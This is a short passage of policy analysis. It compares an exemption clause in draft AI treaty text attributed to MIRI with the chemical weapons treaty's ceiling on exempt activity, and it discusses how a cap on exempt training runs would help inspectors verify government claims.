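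The drafts do not copy the chemical treaty's ceiling on exempt activity. MIRI's exemption clause sets no limit on the size of an exempt training run or on a country's annual total, so an approved run could use ten or a thousand times the normal limit. A ceiling would give inspectors a figure to check when a government said its largest training run was for medicine, though it could not show that the exempt model was harmless.
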